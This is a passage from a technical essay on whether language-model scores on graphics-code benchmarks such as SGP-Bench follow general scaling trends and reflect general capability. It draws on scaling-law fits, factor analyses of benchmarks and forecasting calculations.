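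- **Run every model without the program.** Nobody seems to have done this for graphics code.
- **Keep the question writer separate from the models under test.** Deganutti and colleagues did this for their SVG questions. SGP-Bench meets this condition for Llama and Claude, but not for OpenAI's models.
- **Count unfinished answers separately and run them again.** Gupta and Hebbar counted them but did not rerun them with a higher limit. The *PixelBench* team did rerun them, for its drawing tasks.
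- **Publish the prompt, output limit and reasoning effort.** Gupta and Hebbar give the range of output limits, and Luo and colleagues give the prompt, but neither paper states the reasoning effort.

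## Do the trends match those on general benchmarks?

Scores on graphics code rise with model size, as they usually do on general benchmarks, but it is less clear that they follow the same curve. Between the Llama 3.1 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters, progress slowed about as much on CAD questions as on MMLU, but it almost stopped on SVG questions. Scores on general benchmarks also rise less regularly than the term "scaling law" suggests, so an uneven trend on a narrow test is not unusual.

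### The S-shaped curve

A model's loss can fall along a smooth power law, but accuracy has a floor near chance and a ceiling at 100%. A curve that relates accuracy to compute therefore has to flatten at both ends. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, credit Finnveden and Owen with fitting an S-shaped curve to the logarithm of training compute. For a test with four options, the curve is

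accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(-z))

z = a + b × log10(C)

where C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results. The quantity z is the log-odds of the accuracy after correction for chance. In log-odds the S-curve becomes a straight line, and each tenfold increase in compute adds b. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, use the same 25% floor for four-option tests.

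Suppose b is 1 and a small model has a z of -2, and so an accuracy of 34%. Each tenfold increase in compute would then raise its accuracy, to 45%, 63%, 80%, 91% and finally 96%. The last gain is much smaller than the middle ones, although every step adds the same amount to the log-odds. A slowdown in raw accuracy near the top of the scale can therefore fit the curve, but a slowdown in log-odds does not.

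Some researchers let the curve level off below 100%. For example, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses a formula with one constant for the score at which the curve levels off and another for the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.

### How well the curve predicts

Meta used an S-curve to forecast its 405-billion-parameter model's score on ARC Challenge, the test of school science. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company first trained small models with up to 10^22 operations and fitted a straight line relating compute to the log-probability of the correct answer. It then fitted an S-curve relating that log-probability to accuracy. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a similar two-step fit, from compute to loss and from loss to score, as the traditional approach.

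The forecast was only slightly too low. Only its first step extrapolated over four orders of magnitude, although Meta describes the whole forecast that way. For the second step, Meta added its Llama 2 models, the largest of which had used about a fiftieth of the new model's compute, so the accuracy curve had to be extrapolated much less far.

The errors are larger over many tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan et al., 2026) fitted S-curves to predict accuracy from loss on 66 tasks and tested them on new training runs. The predictions missed by 3.56 percentage points on average, even with the true loss as input. On MMLU they missed by 3.57 points, while guessing the average score from earlier runs missed by 3.87. Most of the models had a billion parameters or fewer, so they were probably too close to chance on MMLU for any curve to help much.

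A neural network that used the loss on each of 256,000 tokens, along with the model's earlier scores, cut the average prediction error to 1.99 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that averaging the loss discards useful information and that no simple formula fits every task. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) offers more support for formulas, reporting low errors on 14 benchmarks, but fitting its formula requires losses on more than 200 separate sets of text. Both results suggest that a single average loss is not enough to predict benchmark scores well.

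In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked instead what the best models achieve with a given amount of compute. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve meant to lie above 98% of models, then checked it against models from the following months. The share of models below the curve differed from 98% by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Four of the six curves stayed accurate over time. On hard mathematics, newer models kept exceeding what earlier models had achieved with the same compute.

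Gains between generations on graphics code could likewise come from more compute or from better use of the same amount.

### How often do general tests scale smoothly?

Lourie and colleagues found smooth improvement on only 18 of 46 tasks, using models that Gadre and colleagues had trained on several collections of text. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They give no numerical cut-off for "close", so someone else looking at the same plots might get a somewhat different count.

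On the other 28 tasks, scores fell, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose quickly. Lourie and colleagues note that an S-curve fits the last group better than a straight line does, so the share of tasks that follow some simple curve is higher than the 39% that follow a straight line.

Small changes in the experiment could alter the trend. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, which used different models and test settings. On Commonsense QA, scores changed direction in the first study but followed a clear linear trend in the second, which offered more answer options. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a text, showed no trend in the second study because the models' losses covered too narrow a range.

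The results even depended on which text the researchers used to measure loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, one collection of training text seemed to produce better models than another when they measured loss on web pages, but the order reversed when they measured it on computer code.

These irregularities come mainly from the step between loss and accuracy. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, a scaling law for loss held even for models with 4 million parameters when the researchers tried enough training settings. They could fit the law reliably with 256 settings per model size, but not with 16.

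Most families on SGP-Bench have too few model sizes for a classification like that of Lourie and colleagues.

### Why wrong answers make accuracy hard to forecast

Schaeffer and colleagues trace part of the irregularity to the wrong options, whose probabilities affect which answer a model picks. Larger models often give more probability to the wrong options as well as the correct one, so anyone forecasting accuracy has to predict the probabilities of both.

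Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the result only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer, so the effects have no reason to cancel. The Brier score, which gives partial credit for probability placed on the right answer, tracked compute better than accuracy did. But it did not solve the problem, because it uses probabilities rescaled among the options, and that rescaling had already weakened the link to compute considerably.

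Meta's successful forecast is compatible with this, even though ARC Challenge is also the main example in Schaeffer and colleagues' paper. They studied individual questions, while Meta forecast a total score. Meta also fitted its second step to the accuracy of real models, so the curve already included the typical effect of the wrong options. The curve could still fail if a much larger model tended to choose different wrong answers.

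On SGP-Bench, models write out their reasoning and then choose an option, so the scorer does not compare probabilities. A plausible wrong option can presumably still mislead them. For example, if the code for a fish resembles the code for a leaf, a model that knows more about both could become more confident in either answer.

### Are sudden gains real?

On some tasks, scores stay near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rise quickly. Researchers disagree about whether the underlying ability also changes suddenly. One explanation is that these tasks require many correct steps, so accuracy rises late even if models improve steadily on each step.

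Ruan and colleagues add that many charts include too few models. With five models spread over several orders of magnitude in compute, a steep S-curve looks like a jump. They examined four tasks on which earlier researchers had reported sudden gains. These were subtracting three-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit numbers, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With many more models, the scores followed smooth curves, and results from weak models were enough to predict roughly where the scores of strong models would start to rise sharply.

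Luck in training can also create an apparent jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained many copies of the same model to add numbers, varying only the random choices made at the start of training, and tested them on longer numbers. At many model sizes, the scores fell into a high group and a low group. Comparing a low-scoring copy at one size with a high-scoring copy at the next would show a sudden gain, even though the trend within each group is smooth.

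A second 405-billion-parameter Llama, trained the same way from a different random start, might score somewhat higher or lower on SVG questions than the first. Developers usually release one model of each size, so this kind of luck could affect any comparison within a family. SGP-Bench's margins of error do not include it, because they reflect only the choice of questions.

### When larger models do worse

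Larger models do worse on some tasks, a pattern called inverse scaling. One example in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) is hindsight neglect, in which a model judges whether a bet was worth taking. The prompt includes solved examples with correct but misleading answers, followed by a bet whose outcome doesn't match its expected value, such as a bad bet that won. Scores start near chance and fall below it at about 10^22 operations of training compute. Later researchers found that scores on many such tasks rise again in still larger models.

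Hindsight neglect comes from a set of tasks that researchers collected because larger models did badly on them. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in eight ordinary benchmarks with pictures. They compared larger and smaller models from four families on each type of question. The smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%).

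Many of those cases could be due to chance. Only 133 of the 375 are significant at the 5% level, and if size made no difference, up to about 520 of the 10,434 comparisons would be significant by chance. The strongest cases are much more convincing. On a jigsaw task, Qwen3-VL scored 84% with 4 billion parameters and 62% with 32 billion, while Molmo 2 scored 79% with 4 billion and 59% with 8 billion. The larger Molmo 2 model also did worse than the smaller one on the *SPHINX* puzzles.

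Long answers may explain some of the cases where small models beat large ones. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, selected 115 standard problems on which this had happened. When told to answer briefly, the large models improved by 26 percentage points and the small ones lost 3. However, Hakim chose problems that the large models had failed, so their scores would probably rise somewhat under almost any new prompt. Testing a prompt that changed something other than length would show how much brevity itself helped.

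As on the picture benchmarks, overall accuracy on SGP-Bench is fairly steady across model sizes, but accuracy on the separate parts is less so. The eight families include 11 steps from one model size to the next, which gives 55 comparisons across the five types of SVG question. In 13 of them, the larger model got at least five fewer questions right, although overall accuracy fell at just one step. Only three of the 13 falls exceed their margins of error. The largest fall is Qwen-1.5's 18-point drop on counting between 32 and 72 billion parameters.

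### Predicting one test from others

Ordinary scaling laws require knowing each model's training compute, which many developers keep secret, and their constants differ between model families. Ruan and colleagues avoid both problems by using scores on familiar tests to predict scores on a new one. They call this an observational scaling law because it uses existing models instead of new training runs.

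1. **Find what the familiar tests have in common.** The researchers collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then combined the scores into a few weighted sums that preserve most of the differences between models. Three such components accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first alone for nearly 80%.
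2. **Relate the components to compute.** Within a family, the first component rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Families differed in how much they gained from the same compute.
3. **Predict the new task.** The researchers fitted an S-curve from the components to scores on the new task, using weaker models only, and used it to predict stronger ones.

In symbols, the last two steps are

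S = θ × log10(C) + ν

z = β · S + α

S is a model's list of component scores, and θ and ν are constants for its family. The weights β show how much each component matters for the new task, α is another constant, and z is the log-odds of the predicted score. Only the first equation contains compute, so the second works for closed models too.

In the main test, the researchers fitted their curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then used them to predict the performance of 30 stronger ones. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newly released models, including the largest Llama 3.1. The predictions held up well on the four tasks on which abilities had supposedly appeared suddenly. On a test of models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, scores from weaker models accurately predicted GPT-4's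 result.

Cai and colleagues are less satisfied with the method, arguing that it needs too many separate constants and therefore fits poorly and predicts weakly. In their analysis of 12 benchmarks, skill-specific patterns described progress better than a single overall law. A model family could therefore improve quickly at mathematics but slowly at following instructions, and we could not tell from its average score which of the two a new test resembled.

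### Llama 3.1 on graphics code and general tests

Llama 3.1's results on graphics code and general benchmarks can be compared directly, because Meta published general scores for the same three model sizes that Qiu and colleagues tested. Meta trained all three on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so a model with ten times the parameters also took roughly ten times the compute to train.

The table converts each score to log-odds after correction for chance. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options per question, GPQA has difficult science questions with four options each, and MATH has competition problems with written answers. The last two columns give the gain in log-odds per tenfold increase in parameters.

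| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B | Gain per tenfold, 8B to 70B | Gain per tenfold, 70B to 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGP-Bench, SVG | -0.91 | -0.27 | -0.24 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| SGP-Bench, CAD | -0.27 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| MMLU | 0.37 | 1.27 | 1.59 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| MMLU-Pro | -0.30 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| GPQA | -2.15 | -0.90 | -0.63 | 1.33 | 0.36 |
| ARC Challenge | 1.26 | 2.60 | 3.14 | 1.42 | 0.72 |
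| MATH | 0.08 | 0.75 | 1.04 | 0.72 | 0.37 |

Progress slows on every test in the table, whereas the last two columns would match if the scores followed the simple S-curve. The rate of progress on MMLU falls to 43% of its earlier value, and the rates on the other general tests fall to between 27% and 52%. CAD is within that range, at 33%, but SVG is far below it, at 6%.

Progress did not slow on every general test. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, the rate rose from 0.47 to 0.88, but with so few problems that increase is well within the margin of error.

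If SVG's rate had fallen to 43% of its earlier value, as MMLU's did, the largest model would have scored about 61.6% on SVG, but it scored 58.0%. This 3.6-point shortfall is larger than the simple margin of error (about 2.6 points) but smaller than the worst-case margin for grouped questions (about 5 points), so the evidence that SVG slowed more than MMLU is moderate. The same calculation for CAD gives 72.6%, less than a point above the actual 71.7%.

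Meta used the 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller models in the family after pretraining. This may explain part of the general slowdown, since it would narrow the largest model's lead on many tests at once. The compression and length limit in the SGP-Bench run might explain why SVG stands out, which the training method doesn't.

The flat SVG average also combines gains on counting and colour questions with losses on the other three question types, although none of these changes exceeds its margin of error.

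### What "aligned with the scaling law" can mean

Qiu and colleagues describe understanding of graphics programs as "aligned with the scaling law of LLMs". The weakest reading is that larger models score higher, as they do on general tests. The SGP-Bench results support this, since the largest model beat the smallest in all eight families.

Nobody has shown the stronger claim that graphics scores follow the same curve as scores on general tests. The CAD results for Llama 3.1 are consistent with the slowdown on general tests, and the SVG results less so. A reliable comparison would need many more model sizes, trained in the same way and tested on both kinds of question.

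The claim could also mean that general scores predict graphics scores. This is the most useful reading, because it would let someone estimate a model's graphics score without running the test. There seems to be no published observational scaling law for SGP-Bench. However, eight models appear in both SGP-Bench and Meta's table of general results, which is enough for a rough trial using MMLU in place of the components.

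The four models with the lowest MMLU scores are Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. A straight line fitted to their log-odds on MMLU and SGP-Bench gives these predictions for the other four, in percent:

| Model | SVG, predicted | SVG, actual | CAD, predicted | CAD, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.7 | 60.9 | 70.9 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.3 | 58.0 | 73.6 | 71.7 |
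| GPT-4o | 64.7 | 63.3 | 75.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.2 |

The predictions are off by an average of about 2 points on both parts of the test. Predicting that the stronger models would score the same as Llama 3.1 70B would have given errors of 5.0 points on SVG and 3.9 on CAD. General scores therefore help predict graphics scores across developers. The largest error, 4.3 points, is again for the SVG score of the 405-billion-parameter Llama.

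This is encouraging but far from proof. Four models are very few for fitting a line, and Meta may have tested slightly different versions of some of them than Qiu and colleagues did. All eight models also date from before reasoning training became common. GPT-5's later SVG score of 77.5% would correspond on the same line to about 96% on MMLU. At that level, strong models get so few questions wrong that the test can barely tell them apart. Extending the prediction to current models would require harder general tests.

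## What can a narrow result show about general capability?

A good score on graphics code is some evidence that a model is generally capable, but it can also come from training on that one skill. Predicting a narrow score from a general one is safer, because a general score averages over many tests. Even so, a general score can leave about half the variation in a narrow score unexplained, and more among models of similar strength.

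People infer general ability from narrow tests, and narrow ability from general tests. Someone who learns that a model can recognise a fish from its SVG code may conclude that it reasons well in general. Someone who needs help with CAD files may pick the model at the top of a general leaderboard. A correlation has the same value in both directions, but the two inferences fail for different reasons. Inferring general ability from a narrow test fails if the developer trained the narrow skill directly, while inferring a narrow skill from general tests fails if the skill depends on something those tests barely cover.

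### How closely do benchmark scores agree?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and -1 if one reverses the other. The median over all pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. (Epoch AI's methods notes swap the last two figures and count only 15 benchmarks, apparently by mistake.) A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as a second mathematics test would.

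The correlation for any single pair of tests is less reliable, since some pairs may share as few as five models. With five models, two unrelated tests would give a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

If benchmarks agree this broadly, one number per model might summarise most of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated such a number with the formula

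score = 1 / (1 + e^(-α(C - D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They put GPT-4o's capability at 1.77 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula gives GPT-4o 33% and GPT-5 88%.

The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other results link them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation, although the researchers had fitted it to those same scores.

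The Epoch Capabilities Index is a regularly updated version of this number, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores per model and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field. The index's correlations with individual benchmarks range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. These correlations are partly circular because each benchmark also goes into the index.

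What counts as general capability also depends on which tests are included. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

### What a correlation of 0.7 leaves unexplained

Suppose a general score and a narrow score have a correlation r of 0.7. The share of variation in the narrow score that the general score explains is

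r^2 = 0.49

and the spread that remains, as a fraction of the original spread, is

sqrt(1 - r^2) = 0.71

If narrow scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, about 95% of models score within 20 points of the average. Knowing a model's general score narrows that range only to about 14 points on either side of the predicted score. A model one standard deviation above average in general capability should score about 7 points above average on the narrow test, but it has a 16% chance of scoring below average.

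The correlation also depends on which models the researchers include. Suppose they keep only models of similar strength, so that general scores vary less, but the variation in narrow scores that general scores don't explain stays the same. The last column below gives the chance that the two tests rank a random pair of models in the same order.

| Spread of general scores | Correlation | Variation explained (%) | Same order (%) |
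|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 49 | 75 |
| Half | 0.44 | 19 | 65 |
| A quarter | 0.24 | 6 | 58 |

These figures assume bell-shaped distributions, but the effect has the same direction for other distributions too. A correlation measured across a wide range of models overstates how much a leaderboard helps in choosing between two of the current best. A weak correlation among the best models also does not show that general capability no longer matters.

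Release dates can instead make two tests look more closely related than they are. For example, general progress over several years might give the scores on two tests a shared standard deviation of 20 points, while each test adds unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 10 points. The correlation would then be 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8 over the whole period, but zero among models released in the same month.

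In an example from Epoch AI, the evaluator METR measures how long a task a model can complete, with results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other tests.

### Does skill at drawing indicate general capability?

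Chen and colleagues write that SVG generation is "a reliable indicator of broader model competence". They base this on the ranking of models on SGP-GenBench, their test of drawing from a description, which matched their view of the models' general abilities. They named five models in support but did not calculate a correlation with any general score.

As a rough check, we can compare Ho and colleagues' capability estimates for five models with the same models' drawing scores on the part of SGP-GenBench that tests colours, positions and numbers of objects.

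| Model | General capability | Drawing score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.51 | 77.5 |
| o4-mini | 2.47 | 71.0 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning mode | 2.22 | 84.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 48.3 |

The rank correlation between drawing skill and general capability is only 0.2. Most of the disagreement comes from Claude, which draws best but ranks fourth in general capability. Among the four OpenAI models, the correlation is 0.8. Drawing skill may therefore be a better guide to general capability within one developer's models than across developers, but there are too few models to settle the question, and the two teams may have used different reasoning settings.

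A stronger objection comes from another result in the same paper, where training on drawing lifted the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 above GPT-4o and o1 on this test. That doesn't show that the small model had become more capable than o1 in general. Drawing may still be a fair indicator for models with no special training in it, but users of a closed model usually can't tell whether it has had such training.

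### What a single number leaves out

On some tests, Ho and colleagues found patterns in the errors that remained after predicting scores from one number, so that number leaves out more than noise. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic has concentrated more on code and Google more on tasks with images.

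Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for such patterns across the benchmarks behind the index. The first principal component explained about half of the variation in scores and had a positive weight on every benchmark listed. CadEval, a CAD test, had a weight of 0.24, and the others ranged from 0.19 to 0.30, so CAD scores rose and fell with the rest to a fairly typical degree. However, the analysis filled in missing scores using similar models, which may have made the shared pattern look stronger.

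The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models with high values on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively weak in vision and advanced mathematics. It got its name because the five highest values all belonged to Claude models and the five lowest to OpenAI models. It is hard to predict from this component how well a model with a high value would read a drawing from its code, because the task is partly programming and partly geometry.

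Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look similar in both worlds. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not bring exceptional results in advanced mathematics.

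One way to distinguish the two possibilities is to test an unusual skill that developers have not trained and see whether it improves with general capability. Reading graphics code was a good candidate in 2024 but is a worse one now, because researchers have published training methods for it and at least one developer, the InternVL team, reports SGP-Bench scores for its own models.

### How strong is the general factor?

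Three further studies use methods that psychologists apply to human intelligence tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, 19 of which had scores on all five main benchmarks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a July 2026 leaderboard on which 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

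Each study estimated how much of the variation one dominant component or factor explains, and how much the tests still agree after adjusting for release date or model size.

| Study | Adjustment | Share of the largest factor (%) | Mean correlation between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | release date | 90 before, 77 after | 0.82 before, 0.71 after |
| Kearns | model size | 72 before | 0.64 before, 0.48 after |
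| Zhu | release date | 74.5 before, 59.6 after | 0.79 before |

The shares are not strictly comparable, because Krakauer's is a share of all variation, while the other two come from factor analysis, which first sets aside variation specific to a single test. Zhu's fall of 14.9 points is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from a fall of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3. But in all three studies, the tests still have a good deal in common after the adjustment. Adjusting for date removes real progress along with any misleading trend, so the lower figures may understate what the tests share.

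Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have specialised. It accounted for 92% of the variation in scores among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. Among the four later models with complete scores on a set of four tests, it accounted for 64%. These samples are tiny, and the share could also have fallen because the later models were closer in strength. Krakauer also found no reliable second factor wherever there were enough models to run a significance test. On Zhu's 2026 leaderboard, the first component accounted for 79% of all variation, which is hard to reconcile with a continuing decline, although the tests were different.

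Krakauer also subtracted the main component from the scores and found that seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks were then negative. He reads this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another, but the subtraction almost guarantees this result. The component weights all five benchmarks nearly equally, so what remains of a model's five scores must add up to about zero, and a positive remainder on one test requires a negative one elsewhere. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be about -0.25, which is close to the -0.24 Krakauer found.

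### Is the general factor only a measure of size?

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor is a proxy for the number of parameters, but the evidence is mixed. Size accounted for less than half (47%) of the variation in the factor. Converting the scores to a log-odds scale was enough to replace the factor with three main ones, which covered 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variation. Adding model size to the analysis left those figures almost unchanged, at 41%, 36% and 14%.

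In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same leaderboard. They analysed more than 4,000 open models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks and compared six possible factor structures. They preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. It predicted held-out answers better than a general factor alone, scoring 0.95 against 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Six unrelated factors also scored 0.95 but explained the correlations between the benchmarks less well.

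In this analysis, the general factor rose very consistently with model size, with a reliability of 0.97 out of 1. The specific factor for MMLU-Pro had a reliability of 0.57, and the other five specific factors were below 0.4. A measure of general capability should rise with size if larger models are better at most things, so this link alone is no reason to dismiss the factor. The link also doesn't show that a single ability causes the scores, because larger models usually get more training of every kind.

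The general factor is also a poor guide to small differences at the top of a leaderboard. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by this factor, the order was similar to the original (rank correlation 0.86), but only one of the models in the top 1% stayed there.

### What would make a narrow test evidence of a wider ability?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Kearns explains two of its classic requirements with mathematics tests. Scores on two mathematics tests should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and more strongly than either correlates with scores on, for example, a history test (discriminant validity). Otherwise the scores are not evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

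A claim that SGP-Bench measures spatial reasoning would need evidence that its scores agree more closely with scores on other spatial tests than with scores on tests of history or law. Its two parts, SVG and CAD, do agree closely with each other. Their accuracies have a correlation of 0.94 across 27 of the 34 models that Qiu and colleagues tested, and 0.85 among the nine of these that scored at least 50% on SVG. But general capability could explain most of this agreement, because MMLU scores predicted accuracy on both parts to within about 2 points for a few strong models.

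Zhu proposes two tests for anyone who wants to show that a new benchmark measures something distinct.

1. **Check whether the benchmark stands apart.** Adjust every score for release date, then use factor analysis to see whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor.
2. **Check whether several factors predict it better than an average.** Leave the new benchmark out and summarise the others, once as a single average and once as several factors. Then compare how well each summary predicts the missing scores.

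According to Zhu, a benchmark that passes both tests measures a separate ability. One that passes only the second shares some finer structure with the other benchmarks, and one that passes neither mostly tracks general progress. The second test works only if the set includes related benchmarks. A skill unlike anything else in the set would have to be compared with a measure from outside it.

Zhu applied these tests to four economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and tasks with many steps. The benchmarks failed the first test because the data supported only one factor. They narrowly passed the second, as three factors predicted 81% of the variation in the economic scores and a single average of the other benchmarks predicted 77%. The single average predicted better when the methods were based on decision trees, but these methods were less accurate overall. Three factors also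 improved the predictions for the other eight benchmarks, so the finer structure was not specific to economic tasks.

The same approach would work for graphics code if researchers gave one large group of models SGP-Bench, a grid test such as *PixelBench*, geometry problems, visual puzzles and some unrelated tests. If graphics-code scores helped predict grid and puzzle scores even after accounting for general capability and release date, that would be evidence of a wider spatial ability. The tests should also differ in format, because if they all used long lists of coordinates and four answer options, the shared factor could be skill at reading numbers or at multiple choice.

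Such a study would need about 130 models for each correlation to tell a true value of 0.79 from one of 0.68, assuming two separate groups of models. Using the same models for both correlations would reduce the number, but a dozen would rarely be enough.

Experiments could show more than correlations. If training on graphics code improved grid and puzzle scores more than an equal amount of other training did, the tests would share something a model can learn. Qiu and colleagues reported gains on general tests after training on graphics code, but they did not compare them with gains from an equal amount of other training.

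### Reading a high or a low score

Suppose a new model scores 85% on SGP-Bench's SVG questions, well above GPT-5's 77.5%. This would be fairly good evidence of a strong model if its developer had not trained it on SVG tasks, and much weaker evidence if the developer had. Training on captions put the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 slightly ahead of the 110-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5, but that result alone would not show that Llama is the more capable model.

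Following instructions is another skill that can improve without a general gain. Hardy and colleagues found that models set up to use a chat format scored much higher on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions, but slightly lower on the general factor. The models also differed in other ways, so the chat format may not have caused either difference.

High scores on several unrelated narrow tests are much better evidence than one. If each of k tests has a correlation r with general capability, and the tests have nothing else in common, their average has a correlation of

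r × sqrt(k) / sqrt(1 + (k - 1)r^2)

If each test has a correlation of 0.7 with general capability, one test explains 49% of the variation in that capability, the average of four explains 79%, and the average of ten explains 91%. This averaging makes a general index more informative than a single test. The gain is smaller if the tests overlap, as SVG and CAD questions do, or if the developer trained the model for all of them.

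The first step after a low score is to check the answers, because a wrong format or a short output limit can make a strong model look weak. If the answers are complete and still wrong, the model has a real gap in that skill. One such gap is enough to refute any claim that the model can do everything people find easy. It is much weaker evidence about the model's average ability, because a strong model can still score below average on one narrow test.

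A low score is also a poor basis for predicting that a model's successors will fail, given late jumps like the one on *PixelBench*.

### Forecasting a skill that nobody has tested

A model's score on a general index is not enough to forecast its score on a new test. The formula by Ho and colleagues also requires the test's difficulty and slope, which researchers can estimate only from the results of models that have taken it. Until then, general scores can at most suggest how models will rank on the test.

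Kearns ran what may be the closest published trial for graphics code. One of its 19 tasks, "Geometric shapes", asks which shape a piece of SVG code draws. Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other 18 tasks, used the weaker 80% of models to learn how those abilities relate to the SVG scores, and then predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error, on a transformed scale, was 1.28 with model size alone, 0.47 with principal components and 0.37 with Kearns's own method. Other test scores therefore predicted this skill far better than model size did.

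The trial was easier than forecasting a new skill, because Kearns already had SVG scores for about 3,500 weaker models, and all the tasks came from the same benchmark. The accuracy of Kearns's method also varied between tasks, with an error of 0.08 on questions about a table of penguins and 5.88 on working out when a person was free during the day.

Forecasts become much less reliable when the new model is far stronger than the ones already tested. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 58.5%, 63.3% and 67.4% on the SVG questions, in the same order as their capability estimates of 1.66, 1.77 and 1.81. A straight line fitted to their chance-corrected log-odds predicts about 95% for GPT-5, which scored 77.5%. The three older models span only 0.15 in estimated capability, and GPT-5 is 0.84 above the strongest of them, so small errors in the estimates can change the prediction a lot.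 Raising Claude's estimate by 0.1 would lower the prediction to 88%. Mistakes in the official answers may also keep any model from reaching 95%.

When the model is available, a small direct test is usually better than a forecast. In the earlier example, a general score predicted a narrow one to within about 14 points, whereas asking the model 100 independent questions measures the narrow skill to within about 10 points.
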